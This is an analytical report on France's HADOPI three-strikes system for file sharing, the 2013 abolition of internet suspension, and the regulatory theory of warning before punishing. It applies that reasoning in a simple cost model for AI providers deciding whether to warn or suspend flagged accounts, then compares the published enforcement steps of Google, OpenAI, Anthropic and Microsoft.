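A household can stop sharing files but keep watching pirated films through streaming sites. Horten (2012), in *Hadopi*, made this point within days of the 95% claim. She cited an analysis by the newspaper Le Figaro, which found that the number of French file sharers fell from 4.5 million to 3 million during 2011, while visitors to streaming sites rose from 6.5 million to 8.3 million. The streaming figures add up visitors to separate sites, so they may count some people more than once, but streaming clearly grew. France Telecom also told Horten that encrypted traffic had grown markedly since the notices began, which might mean that some users were hiding their downloads.

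Users were already turning to streaming and direct downloads before HADOPI sent any warnings. Giblin recounts that University of Rennes researchers found this shift when they polled 2,000 people by telephone in late 2009, along with a 3% rise in infringement as a whole. In the 2012 survey, Arnold and colleagues found no sign that direct downloads were replacing peer-to-peer networks across the whole sample. Among people with many file-sharing friends, however, those who used direct downloads were less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. Friends can explain which methods HADOPI watches. A survey taken at one moment cannot show that these people switched because of the law, but the result suggests that well-connected users could avoid a warning most easily.

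Among people who used illegal sources, the share using peer-to-peer networks fell from 73% in 2009 to 18% in 2025, according to Arcom. Arcom's chart shows the share using streaming and direct downloads rising from 39% in 2009 to 87% in 2018, then falling to 80% in 2025. Its text gives 23% for 2009 and does not explain the difference. One person may use several methods, so the shares can add up to more than 100% and their total does not reveal which figure is wrong. Streaming and direct downloads became the most common method whichever 2009 figure is used.

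If the 8.3 million peer-to-peer users in 2009 made up 73% of the people using illegal sources, then roughly 11.4 million people used such sources that year. Arcom counted 11.7 million in 2021, so after eleven years of warnings, about as many people in France used illegal sources as before the first e-mail. The number fell to 7.6 million in 2025, after a 2021 law let Arcom extend court-ordered blocks to copies of pirate sites.

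This estimate needs some care because Arcom may not have measured audiences the same way throughout. The French online population grew, so a constant number of pirates was a shrinking share of internet users. The total might also have risen without the warnings. Not everybody who gave up peer-to-peer software switched to another method. Between 2009 and 2025, peer-to-peer networks lost 7 million users, while streaming and direct downloads gained between 1.6 and 3.5 million.

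Other users stayed on peer-to-peer networks but moved out of the system's reach, for example by renting a server in a data centre. The best measurement of this comes from New Zealand, where researchers at the University of Waikato examined internet traffic itself. When the country's graduated response law took effect, peer-to-peer traffic and the number of people using it both fell by at least half at one internet provider. A year later, peer-to-peer traffic was still well below its old level, but encrypted web traffic had grown enormously. The researchers thought that many customers were now using rented servers abroad and downloading the files over an encrypted connection. They stressed that their data came from a single company and that they could not show the law was the cause. Giblin adds that the number of authorised digital music services in New Zealand doubled at about the same time.

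In France, too, other changes could have reduced file sharing. Spotify opened to everyone there in February 2010, eight months before the first warning e-mails, and revenue from music subscriptions grew by more than 90% in the first eleven months of 2011. Connections also became faster, so more people could stream a film instead of leaving peer-to-peer software to download it overnight. Arcom itself concedes that faster connections and the growth of streaming may partly explain why reports from rights holders have fallen so far since 2018, when there were more than 14 million.

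The timing suggests that these explanations account for at least part of the decline. Peer-to-peer audiences were already falling when the bill became law, according to The Register, and the move towards download sites was well under way. Estimating the effect of the warnings would require comparing France with countries that had similar connections and services but sent no warnings, as Danaher and colleagues did for music sales. The official peer-to-peer figures include no such comparison.

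By at least one measure, illegal use has stopped falling. A quarter of French internet users told Arcom in 2026 that they still watched or listened to cultural or sports content illegally, according to Satellifacts' *Arcom* (2026). That share was fairly stable, but the methods were changing again, and social networks had made access easier.

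## Why did France abolish suspension in 2013?

The French government abolished suspension for gross negligence because ministers considered it too harsh a penalty for such a common offence. Nobody could have shown that suspension failed to stop file sharing, because a court had ordered it only once, and the subscriber in that case almost certainly kept his connection.

### What a judge could order

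Under the original bill, HADOPI itself would have suspended connections for between one month and one year. Subscribers could have shortened the period considerably by promising to stop, according to the Assemblée nationale. After the Constitutional Council ruled in June 2009 that only a court could suspend a connection, Parliament gave the power to judges. They could impose a suspension of up to one year for infringement itself, or add one of up to one month to the fine for gross negligence.

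Franck Riester, the deputy in charge of the bill, set out the terms of suspension in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2009). Suspended subscribers had to keep paying for the connection, which Riester regarded as part of the punishment, and could not sign up with another provider in the meantime. A subscriber who broke the ban on new contracts risked a further fine of €3,750 in a negligence case, or two years in prison and a fine of €30,000 after a conviction for infringement. The internet provider had 15 days to cut the connection and risked a fine of €5,000 if it did not.

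The one-year suspension applied only if the infringer also held the internet contract. If the Morels' case had come to court in early 2013, a judge could have cut off Claire's internet access for a month for failing to supervise her connection. The judge could not have imposed the one-year suspension on Théo, who shared the film, because he had no internet contract.

### What deputies objected to in 2009

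Members of the Assemblée's culture committee raised the main objections four years before the government accepted them. Marylise Lebranchu pointed out that subscribers cannot supervise everyone who uses their connection and have no right to monitor other adults in the home. Riester replied that subscribers only had to secure their connection, and that no judge would punish someone who had done so. But suspending a careless subscriber still cuts off everyone else in the home.

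Martine Billard thought the penalty would affect people unequally. A family with several connections would hardly notice it, and people in a block of flats might borrow a neighbour's wifi, which people in the countryside often could not do. Billard also objected that subscribers would lose the service and still have to pay the monthly bill.

Many households bought internet, telephone and television together over one line. The bill required the telephone and television to keep working during a suspension, but Jean Dionis du Séjour said about six million of these subscribers lived in areas where internet providers could not yet separate the services. Upgrading the network would take 12 to 18 months and cost between €70 million and €110 million. Riester answered that judges could impose a fine wherever suspension was impossible, which would have made the penalty depend partly on where the subscriber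 lived.

It is less clear whether a suspended household would have kept its e-mail. In committee, Riester wanted the penalty to cover e-mail at home as well as the web. But the final clause, which HADOPI printed on its notices, mentioned only services of "communication to the public online", which seems not to cover private messages. According to Telecompaper's *Court orders first web suspension for illegal downloading*, access companies had argued that blocking the web while leaving telephone and e-mail in service was technically complex. Official advisers at the CGTI, who met the companies in late 2008, had proposed redirecting a suspended customer's traffic to a closed platform that would strictly limit browsing.

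### One order, and probably no cut

On 3 June 2013, a court in Montreuil, outside Paris, fined a man €600 for gross negligence and suspended his internet access for 15 days, a ruling he could still appeal. Someone had apparently used his connection to share only a couple of works, according to Techdirt's *First French File-Sharer Sentenced To Disconnection Under Hadopi* (2013).

Accounts differ on whether he ever went offline. Blocman writes that the sanction was "implemented once". Digital TV Europe's *French piracy rates stable as government ends three strikes law* (2013) reports both that the measure had never been implemented and that a judge had cut off one person's connection. Moody's *French Farce* (September 2013) relays a report from the French site PC INpact that the law changed before anyone carried out the order. In France, people already convicted generally benefit when the law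 becomes milder, so the suspension lapsed.

The best evidence supports Moody. The prosecutor had to send any suspension order to HADOPI's rights protection commission, which then instructed the internet provider. According to HADOPI's *Rapport d'activité 2012-2013* (2013), published after the government had abolished the penalty, the commission had received no suspension orders. The man's provider therefore had no instruction to cut him off. Blocman may have meant only that a court had imposed the penalty. The commission would also have received any enforceable order against a convicted infringer, so it seems nobody had lost their connection under the one-year version of the penalty either.

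### The Lescure report and the decree

In May 2013, Pierre Lescure, a former head of the television channel Canal+, gave the president a report on cultural policy in the digital age. According to the Assemblée nationale, Lescure wanted to keep the warnings but drop suspension, decriminalise the offence and cut the maximum fine from €1,500 to €60. He also proposed closing HADOPI and giving its work to the broadcasting regulator. The Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 44151* adds that he wanted to strengthen the educational phase and to require subscribers to take suitable steps to secure their connections, rather than guarantee that the connections were secure.

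The culture ministry explained Lescure's reasoning in its answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 32780*. Lescure believed the system had only just reached its normal pace and had already had significant effects. Ending it would have brought private downloaders back under ordinary infringement law. Lescure thought a lighter version would be more acceptable to the public and just as effective, because the educational effect of the warnings mattered more than the threat of a severe penalty. The warnings may have mattered more, but HADOPI's figures could not support that claim.

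The government issued *Décret no 2013-596 du 8 juillet 2013* two months later. It repealed paragraph III of article R. 335-5, the paragraph that allowed suspension for gross negligence. From 10 July, a court could impose only a fine for that offence.

In its announcement, the Ministère de la Culture called suspension totally unsuited to the modern world. It argued that the internet had become essential for access to culture, especially for young people, and that the state should stop setting creators against internet users by threatening to cut users off. Enforcement would concentrate on sites that made money from pirated works. The minister, Aurélie Filippetti, also called the sanction "disproportionate". The ministry based its case on principle and policy and did not argue that suspension had failed to deter people. It even cited the Montreuil order as proof that the penalty was not purely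 theoretical.

The government did not adopt the rest of Lescure's plan as readily. The maximum fine stayed at €1,500, and HADOPI survived after the government abandoned an early attempt to transfer its work by amendment. In the authority's next *Rapport d'activité* (2014), its president, Marie-Françoise Marais, called that attempt botched.

The decree ended suspension only for negligence, as FrenchKat pointed out on a copyright law blog the day after the government signed it. People often describe the decree as the end of all internet suspension in France. Moody, for example, wrote that disconnection was no longer available for people accused of unauthorised downloading. But the power to suspend a convicted infringer was in a statutory provision, article L. 335-7, which the government could not repeal by decree. That power probably still stands, since only Parliament could remove it, but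 FrenchKat's and Blocman's notes both date from 2013, so they don't show whether Parliament has since done so.

The remaining power to suspend could matter in a serious case. In 2012–13, HADOPI referred one file to prosecutors as infringement without waiting for the third step. Agents had recorded more than 1,500 acts of sharing, involving over 600 works and nine programs, and the commission decided that an educational approach was unsuitable. A court could still have ordered a suspension in such a case after the decree if the person responsible also held the internet contract, because France had ruled out suspension only for careless subscribers.

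### Was suspension proportionate?

A penalty that restricts a basic freedom is proportionate if it serves its aim, no milder measure would work as well, and its burden is not excessive compared with the harm.

Suspension would have served the aim a little by stopping people from sharing files over one line for a few weeks, often more than a year after the first e-mail. In *Amendement n° 26* (2009), the deputies Alain Suguenot and Lezeau argued that a month offline added little deterrence to a €1,500 fine. They also thought that a suspended subscriber could sign up with another company at almost no risk, because the new company would not know about the ban and nobody would tell HADOPI. Dionis du Séjour added that people who copied works for profit would have other ways of getting online. Suspension also worked against the government's wish to move people to legal services, since a household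 with no internet cannot use those either.

The case for suspension was weakest on why it was needed when a milder penalty, the fine, already existed. Suguenot and Lezeau proposed keeping only the fine, as the government did four years later. A fine is easier to enforce and does not stop a teenager from doing homework online, although it does come out of the household's budget. Supporters of suspension needed a reason to think it would deter people whom a fine would not. A wealthy family, for example, might pay €600 without much thought but dread a month offline. But the committee heard no evidence of this, and Riester's readiness to accept a fine wherever the network could not handle a suspension suggests that suspension was not essential.

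The balance between burden and harm is harder to judge. Riester's report estimated that piracy of music, film, television and books cost €1.2 billion in 2007. That is about €105 a year for each of the roughly 11.4 million people who used illegal sources in 2009. The loss may be lower, because people who copy a film would not always have bought it. Suspension, in turn, prevents a whole household, including people who never shared a file, from using its connection for job applications, banking or schoolwork for up to a month.

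The culture committee tried to limit this harm by adopting an amendment that required judges to fit the penalty to the person, and Riester expected them to take account of anyone who needed the internet for work. Even with that safeguard, 15 days offline might be a nuisance for someone with a smartphone and an office, but could make a jobseeker miss an interview. That suspension, on top of a €600 fine, looks excessive for the couple of works in the Montreuil case.

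### Do warnings need a severe penalty behind them?

Rights holders' best argument comes from Michel Thiollière, who reported on the bill for the Sénat. In a passage that Riester quotes, he argued that prevention is more credible and effective if there is a real threat of punishment at the end. On this view, suspension could have worked without a court ever using it. HADOPI's 2013 model notice warned subscribers that they risked a fine of up to €1,500 and a suspension of up to one month, and some parents may have feared the suspension more. French iTunes sales rose in spring 2009, when the bill threatened people with disconnection. This is some evidence for Thiollière's view, although there are other possible explanations.

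But Thiollière was talking about a credible threat, and by the end of June 2013 a court had ordered only one suspension, although nearly 6% of French internet subscribers had received a first notice. A subscriber who knew those numbers had little reason to fear losing the connection. Because the government then dropped the penalty on principle, the French record doesn't show whether suspension would have deterred people if courts had used it regularly.

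HADOPI kept sending notices after the decree abolished suspension, so we can roughly compare the periods before and after. Up to 30 June 2013, it had sent 1,912,847 first notices and 186,153 second notices, or 9.7 second notices for every 100 first ones. By 1 September 2014, the totals had reached 3,500,503 and 359,092, according to the Assemblée nationale. In those fourteen months, HADOPI sent 10.9 second notices for every 100 first ones. If fear of suspension had been deterring a large share of warned subscribers, we might expect a much bigger rise.

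This is weak evidence, because the ratio also depends on detection and staffing, and even the small rise may be unrelated to the decree. Many subscribers may also not have heard that France had abolished the penalty. A moderate loss of deterrence could easily go unnoticed in these totals.

HADOPI's claimed success rate was 95% after a first warning in 2012 and 60% after each warning in its *Bulletin d'information trimestriel n°6* (2018). The two figures probably count repeat conduct in different ways, so a supporter of suspension could not safely blame the decree for the difference.

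The fine was not much of a threat either. By 2020, courts had imposed a total of €87,000 in fines over about ten years, according to a calculation by the French magazine Next INpact cited in Techdirt's *France's Terrible Copyright Law, Hadopi, Is Not Quite Dead* (2026). HADOPI could send warnings for years with no suspension and few fines to back them up. Marais insisted in 2014 that the warnings were working and would work better once the government sent clearer signals about HADOPI's future, but she did not ask for suspension to be restored.

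## When does it make sense to warn before punishing?

Warning first makes sense if many of the people an enforcer catches will stop when told to. The enforcer must also be able to catch the others again, impose a harsher penalty on them, and tolerate the harm they do in the meantime. Scholars worked out these conditions by studying polluters, nursing homes and fisheries, with little data on warnings themselves. In an abstract included in Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law*, Delcianna Winders calls published data on the effectiveness of warnings "virtually non-existent". Like many other enforcers, HADOPI didn't measure the effect of its warnings, although it sent millions of them.

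### Why not punish at once?

Regulators often respond to a first offence with only a warning. On the simplest economic view, this should encourage violations, because people obey a rule only if breaking it would leave them worse off. In *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (2003), Nyborg and Telle describe how Norway's pollution authority sends a warning letter to firms that breach their permits. Except in very severe cases, it prosecutes only firms that ignore the letter, and most firms seem to comply.

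*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gave the best-known justification for warning before punishing. Much of it came from Braithwaite's fieldwork with nursing home inspectors in Australia and the United States. Some owners cared mainly about money and some managers mainly about residents, but most people wanted both. For example, two owners of bleak, low-standard homes kept residents who could no longer pay, at a substantial loss. An inspector who opens with a fine insults people who would have complied anyway, and they learn to resist inspections. Friendly inspectors also got more information, because staff tipped them off about problems that head office would not pay to fix. But people who would not comply voluntarily can easily exploit an inspector who never punishes anyone.

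Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory. The regulator cooperates until a firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies. They drew the possible responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because most cases should end there. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up a level when the milder response fails. The moderation workers in *Content Moderation Futures* also wanted to escalate this way when people carry on after a warning.

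Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat. This is one official's impression from the 1940s, so we can't apply the percentages to file sharers or chatbot users. The reasoning may still apply, since people who are willing to obey may stop if they see others cheat without being punished.

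Braithwaite explains in *responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, that starting with the mildest response is only a presumption. Some nursing home owners reportedly resented inspectors so much that they let the regulator close their homes rather than obey. Some offences are so profitable that no penalty will deter them. In such cases, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the regulator to take away the offender's means to act.

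### A next step that people believe in

A regulator whose only penalty is drastic may be weaker than it looks. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a licensing body that can take a television station off the air but has no milder penalty. The public would accept this only for an extraordinary offence, so a station that commits an ordinary one has little to fear. Suspension in France had the same weakness. French courts could also impose a fine, the kind of middle step the theory recommends, but they rarely did, and a middle step achieves little if hardly anyone reaches it.

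Regulators can bluff for a while. Ayres and Braithwaite describe British water inspectors who knew that courts imposed tiny fines, so they stressed the humiliation of a court appearance instead. An earlier survey of 96 Australian agencies, which Braithwaite helped conduct, found a group that almost never used their enormous powers. The survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, so it does not show that a severe final penalty keeps most cases at the bottom of the pyramid.

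Warning first also lets a regulator reserve punishment for a few violators, according to Nyborg and Telle. In their numerical example, a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, and complying costs each firm $20,000 per period. The regulator has $100,000 for prosecutions, and each dollar it spends on a case produces a penalty of two dollars. If ten firms break the rule, it can spend $10,000 on each and impose penalties of $20,000, just enough to make compliance worthwhile. With more than ten violators, the penalty falls below the cost of complying. In the next period every firm breaks the rule, and the regulator would need a budget of over $10 million to restore compliance.

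This can happen by accident. Suppose each firm has a 0.8% chance of breaking the rule by mistake, so that eight firms do so in an average period. The chance of more than ten is 18%, and a regulator that prosecutes them all has less than a 5% chance of getting through fifteen periods without losing control. If it warns first, it prosecutes only firms that make a mistake and then fail to correct it:

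0.8% × 0.8% = 0.0064%

The chance of more than ten prosecutions in a period is then practically zero.

HADOPI also had far more cases than it could investigate, so this argument for warnings fits it well, but the rest of the model does not. Nyborg and Telle assume that the regulator checks every firm in every period, and that a firm gains nothing by waiting for the warning because it must still pay the full cost of complying, plus the cost of proving that it has complied. They acknowledge that warnings may not help where detection is unlikely or where people can easily switch compliance on and off. A household can stop file-sharing when the e-mail arrives and resume a month later, and a chatbot user can pause just as easily. An AI provider also has less need to ration punishment, since it can suspend an account without paying for a prosecution, although reviewing appeals takes staff.

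### Meeting the same person again

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails if the regulator meets a profit-seeking offender only once. A foreign visitor who cheats customs, for example, has no reason to care what would happen next time. Even then, they think punishing every minor offender might cost too much.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who deal with each other repeatedly, such as fishers who share a coast or farmers who share an irrigation canal. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight design principles for institutions that manage shared resources over long periods. One is graduated sanctions, which are penalties that start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences. Her later chapter in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009) helps explain why this can work. Some users will follow burdensome rules as long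 as they believe most others do too, and will monitor one another and punish offenders even at a loss to themselves. A small penalty can therefore remind the offender of the rule and reassure other users that somebody is enforcing it.

HADOPI sent its notices privately, so they could not reassure anyone in this way, and other users can't see a warning inside a chatbot either. The users Ostrom describes also know one another, and a fisher cannot easily return under a new identity. According to FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, a member accepts a fine if staying in the group and paying it is worth more than leaving for the best alternative. A fisher with no other harbour will probably pay, but an AI user who can open a new account or switch to another company's model may prefer to leave.

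Even among people who meet repeatedly, graduated sanctions are not always the best design. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions*, Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) simulated users of a shared resource under different policies. When fines were not redistributed, graduated sanctions emerged only if the simulated users based their decisions on similar past situations. Groups may also fail to learn how to use sanctions. In an experiment reported in *Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024), groups that had experienced failed regulation and had no facilitator abandoned enforcement or designed cruder systems.

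### When the accusation may be wrong

Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an honest taxpayer who misunderstands a rule and claims too large a deduction. If the auditor threatens punishment, the taxpayer stops trying to follow the rule and tries to beat the auditor. If the auditor assumes it was a mistake, the taxpayer is more likely to apologise and pay.

Rousseau (2005), in *The use of warnings when intended and measured emissions differ*, examined a different problem, in which a factory obeys the rule but the inspector's measurement is wrong. In the paper's numerical example, each factory is allowed to emit up to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and has a 10% chance of being inspected. One reading in five is 10% too high, so a factory that emits exactly 100 tonnes may be fined for emitting 110. If fines are the only penalty, factories that can reduce emissions cheaply cut them to about 91 tonnes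 to avoid such fines.

Rousseau then lets the inspector warn a factory for a first, small excess and fine only large or repeated ones. The cautious factories no longer cut more than the law requires, and a single faulty reading no longer costs an honest factory money. But other factories deliberately emit 110 tonnes once they learn that the first ten over the limit bring only a warning.

In *The use of warnings in the presence of errors* (2009), Rousseau reports an advantage for warnings when errors are small. In Rousseau's example, adding warnings raises the benefit to society by 7.6% if each tonne avoided is worth €5. At €5.67 a tonne or more, fines alone do better, unless punishing the innocent has a social cost of its own. At €10, each wrongful fine would have to cost society more than €2,879 to justify warnings. European carbon permits cost €21 to €23 a tonne in November 2005, so at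 a realistic price for the harm, the example favours fines unless society is willing to pay a great deal to avoid wrongful ones. Whether warnings are worthwhile depends on how often the enforcer is wrong, how much harm a wrongful punishment does, and how much harm people do after a warning.

### A simple model of warning or suspending

The following model applies the same reasoning to an AI provider. It is an illustration, and the numbers are not estimates for any real company. The provider's system flags an account, and the provider must either warn the user or suspend the account at once. Five quantities determine which choice costs less:

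- *q* is the probability that a flagged account belongs to a real misuser.
- *d* is the share of misusers who stop after a warning.
- *e* is the share of suspended misusers who return by another route, such as a new account.
- *H* is the harm a misuser who carries on does before the provider next detects them.
- *E* is the cost of suspending an innocent user, including lost work and the time spent on an appeal.

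The expected cost of each choice, per flagged account, is:

Warning first: *q*(1 − *d*)*H*

Suspending first: *q* × *e* × *H* + (1 − *q*)*E*

A warning costs something only if a real misuser carries on. A suspension costs something if a misuser gets back in or if the user was innocent. If *d* + *e* is below 1, warning first is better when:

*H* < (1 − *q*)*E* / [*q*(1 − *d* − *e*)]

Suppose the provider flags 100 accounts and 90 belong to misusers. A warning stops three quarters of the misusers, which leaves an average of 22.5 active. If one in ten suspended misusers returns, suspension leaves only 9 active. Warning first therefore leaves 13.5 more misusers active but spares ten innocent users from suspension. This is worthwhile if 13.5*H* is less than 10*E*, which means *H* is below about 0.74*E*. The table shows how the threshold changes with other values, keeping *e* at 0.1.

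| Situation | *q* | *d* | Extra active misusers per 100 flags | Innocent users spared | Warn first if *H* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable flags | 0.9 | 0.75 | 13.5 | 10 | 0.74*E* |
| Unreliable flags | 0.5 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 50 | 6.7*E* |
| Very reliable flags | 0.99 | 0.75 | 14.9 | 1 | 0.07*E* |
| Determined misusers | 0.9 | 0 | 81 | 10 | 0.12*E* |

If a wrongful suspension costs a user €100, the provider in the first row should warn only if a misuser who carries on would do less than about €74 of harm. The limit rises to about €670 with unreliable flags and falls to about €12 with determined misusers, who all ignore the warning. The value of 0.75 for *d* matches Arcom's claim for French subscribers, which is probably too optimistic.

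These differences suggest that a provider should vary its first step with the violation. It could warn users flagged by an unreliable spam filter, but suspend at once when it has strong evidence of a determined attacker. Faster detection also makes warnings safer. If a spammer does the same harm every day, *H* is thirty times as large when the provider takes a month to catch them again as when it takes a day.

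Suspension loses its advantage if enough misusers get around it. If 30% of suspended misusers return and a warning stops 75%, suspension leaves more misusers active than a warning does, and it also hurts innocent users. If *d* + *e* is at least 1, warning first is no worse than immediate suspension in this model, however large *H* is.

### What a second flag proves

The model covers only the first decision. Suspending anyone whom the system flags again after a warning could punish legitimate users, because a novelist who writes violent scenes or a security researcher who asks about malware may trigger the same filter again simply by continuing to work. Rousseau treats a second excess as deliberate because two faulty readings in a row are unlikely, which is reasonable only if errors are random.

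In the case of unreliable flags, the system flags 50 misusers and 50 innocent users. After a warning, 12.5 misusers carry on, and suppose the system flags all of them again. If its errors are random and it also flags one in ten of the innocent users again, 71% of the second flags are correct. If it flags all 50 innocent users again because they are still doing the same legitimate work, only 20% are correct. In that case, the second flag is worse evidence than the first because the warning has stopped most of the misusers, and a provider that automatically suspended everyone flagged twice would suspend four innocent users for every misuser.

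### What the model leaves out

Attackers who receive a warning learn that the provider has detected them, and they may switch to a method that its system misses. If this doubled the harm they did before the next detection, the threshold in the first row of the table would fall from 0.74*E* to about 0.28*E*.

Immediate suspension may also deter people whom the provider has never flagged, which a first warning without a penalty does not do in Arnold and colleagues' model. The harms counted above involve only flagged accounts, so they don't reflect this deterrence. They also omit the harm to other honest users, who may hear about wrongful suspensions and stop asking legitimate questions.

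## What warnings and bans do AI providers use now?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all publish steps that resemble the French ones: a notice, then some limit on use, then a loss of access. None promises to follow the steps in order, and each company detects violations, judges them and imposes penalties itself. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its published totals leave out warnings, so outsiders can't use them to work out how many warned users stopped breaking the rules.

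### The published steps

Google has the most explicit sequence, for developers who use its Gemini models through the API. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists four things the company may do:

1. E-mail the developer to find out what the model is for and how to bring that use within the rules.
2. Limit the developer's use of the API for a time.
3. Suspend access temporarily.
4. Close access permanently, as a last resort and for serious violations.

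The first step is more an inquiry than a threat, since a developer whose crime game keeps triggering a violence filter can explain what the game is. The last step can extend to other Google services, so a developer might lose an email account along with API access. French deputies worried about similar side effects when they debated suspending internet access.

Google has a shorter process for people who use its AI products directly. It notifies them in the product or by e-mail once it has confirmed a violation. If they repeat the violation, Google may restrict their use of its AI products or their whole Google account.

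OpenAI says it can warn users, temporarily suspend their accounts for safety reasons, or close their accounts permanently. The notice gives the reason and may set a deadline for resolving the problem. If the user misses it, OpenAI can close the account. A deadline makes sense for a developer who has to fix a product, perhaps by adding OpenAI's tool for checking text against its rules, but less for someone who typed a forbidden prompt, since that person has nothing to fix and can only avoid doing it again.

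OpenAI's earlier help article *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* did not list temporary suspensions, although the company had described one in 2023. A provider may therefore use steps that its help pages leave out.

Anthropic's middle step affects the model's replies rather than access to the account. Its detection models flag prompts that may break the rules, and a safety filter may then block the reply. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may make these models more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and restore their normal sensitivity after "a period of no or few violations". Ayres and Braithwaite recommended this kind of forgiveness.

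A stricter filter also makes it harder to avoid being flagged. Suppose the normal filter wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000 and the stricter one flags one in 100. Someone who sends 200 harmless prompts in a week has an 82% chance of getting no flags under the normal filter, but only a 13% chance under the stricter one. If Anthropic counted every flag as a violation, an innocent user could stay under the stricter filter for a long time. The word "few" allows for some such errors, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a blocked reply does not by itself indicate a violation.

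Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, mostly to organisations. Once Microsoft has confirmed that abuse has passed a threshold, it e-mails the customer, who can then explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. Microsoft may eventually suspend or end access. Its staff can check what the automated system flagged, but they do not do so for customers that Microsoft has approved for modified monitoring.

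### Warning a company for what its users did

A firm that builds a homework app on Claude may receive a warning because a few pupils asked for something forbidden. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds for violations across the whole account. Like Claire Morel, the subscriber in the earlier example, the firm receives the notice and has to work out who was responsible. It has a better chance of doing so than she did if it keeps records of what each pupil typed.

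Anthropic doesn't explain how it sets these thresholds. A fixed number would be stricter on larger customers. If Anthropic warned every customer with 100 flagged prompts a day, an app that sends a million prompts a day would get a warning when one in 10,000 was flagged, while an app that sends 10,000 would get one only when one in 100 was. A threshold based on the share of flagged prompts would treat the two apps alike, but the larger one could then send a hundred times as many flagged prompts before Anthropic warned it.

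Other people can also lose access because of activity on a shared account. Anthropic may put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while a member's personal account remains in good standing. That member can still use Claude through the personal account, but not through the organisation's.

### When providers skip the warning

OpenAI warns about some violations and closes accounts at once for others. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked reply as the typical response, with bans for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for violence. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff examine the conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to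 revoke access immediately and may also ban the user's other accounts.

This approach fits the model in the previous section, because a person planning an attack may need only one useful answer. But users can't always predict which response they will get. OpenAI says harassment may lead to a warning or a closed account, depending on the circumstances. Some discretion is necessary, because an insulting joke should not bring the same penalty as a month-long campaign against a former partner. But this discretion also means that a user who has never received a warning cannot be sure of getting one before a ban.

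Anthropic also gives itself wide discretion. Its current policy allows it to warn, slow, limit, suspend or terminate access if it suspects that a user may have broken the rules. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) archived an earlier version, in which the company acted if it "learned" of a violation. That sentence did not mention warnings. The new text formally requires less certainty before a ban, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic now bans people on weaker evidence. The addition of warnings probably just brought the policy up to date, because the company's transparency report had already mentioned them in August 2025.

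Automated systems can also cut off access before anyone explains why. In May 2026, a customer on Microsoft's support forum reported an error message about unusual behaviour. Varshney (2026), a forum moderator, replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the customer's Azure resource. Varshney explained that repeated or very frequent requests can lead to such a block, as can activity that triggers a safety check. A badly written program that sends the same request in a loop could therefore look like an attack. This is a single case, and Microsoft may also have e-mailed the customer.

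### Ending a single conversation

The mildest measure is to end a single chat without restricting the user's account. In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Anthropic instructs them to do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or if the user asks. They are not supposed to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

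The user cannot send another message in the closed chat but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic developed the chat-closing feature mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare, which it considers highly uncertain. The feature is unusual as an enforcement step because the possible victim is the model.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company intends the ban only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing remain acceptable.

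The policy sets no special penalty for cruelty. In *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, Sood (2026) cites a reply on X in which "Edwin from Claudedevs" wrote that ending the conversation would remain the main response. Anthropic can still suspend or ban users for breaking this rule, as it can for any other.

Closing a chat hardly stops anyone, because the user can try again within seconds. It probably doesn't deter a determined misuser either. It may inform someone who had not realised how far the conversation had gone, and the message arrives while the person is still typing, whereas Claire's first e-mail could take two months. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends chats, so nobody outside the company can check how well this works. OpenAI also ends some ChatGPT conversations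 over concerns about violence.

### How the French steps differ

Anthropic relies on classifiers, which are versions of Claude instructed or trained to recognise particular violations. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several can monitor an ongoing conversation at once. The table compares detection and the later steps with those in France under the rules that applied before the April 2026 ruling. "None known" means the provider's published descriptions contain no such rule, though it may have one internally.

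| | France | Google (Gemini API) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft (Azure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects violations? | Rights holders' agents | Automated systems and staff | Automated systems, staff and people who report content | Mainly automated classifiers | Automated systems and, for most customers, staff |
| What does the notice contain? | The subscriber's duty, an order to comply and the penalties; since 2021 it may name the work | Questions about how the developer uses the model | The reason and next steps | Not published | Microsoft's finding of abuse |
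| Is there a fixed time limit? | Six months for a second notice, then twelve for the third step | None known | Some warnings set a deadline for the user | None known | None known |
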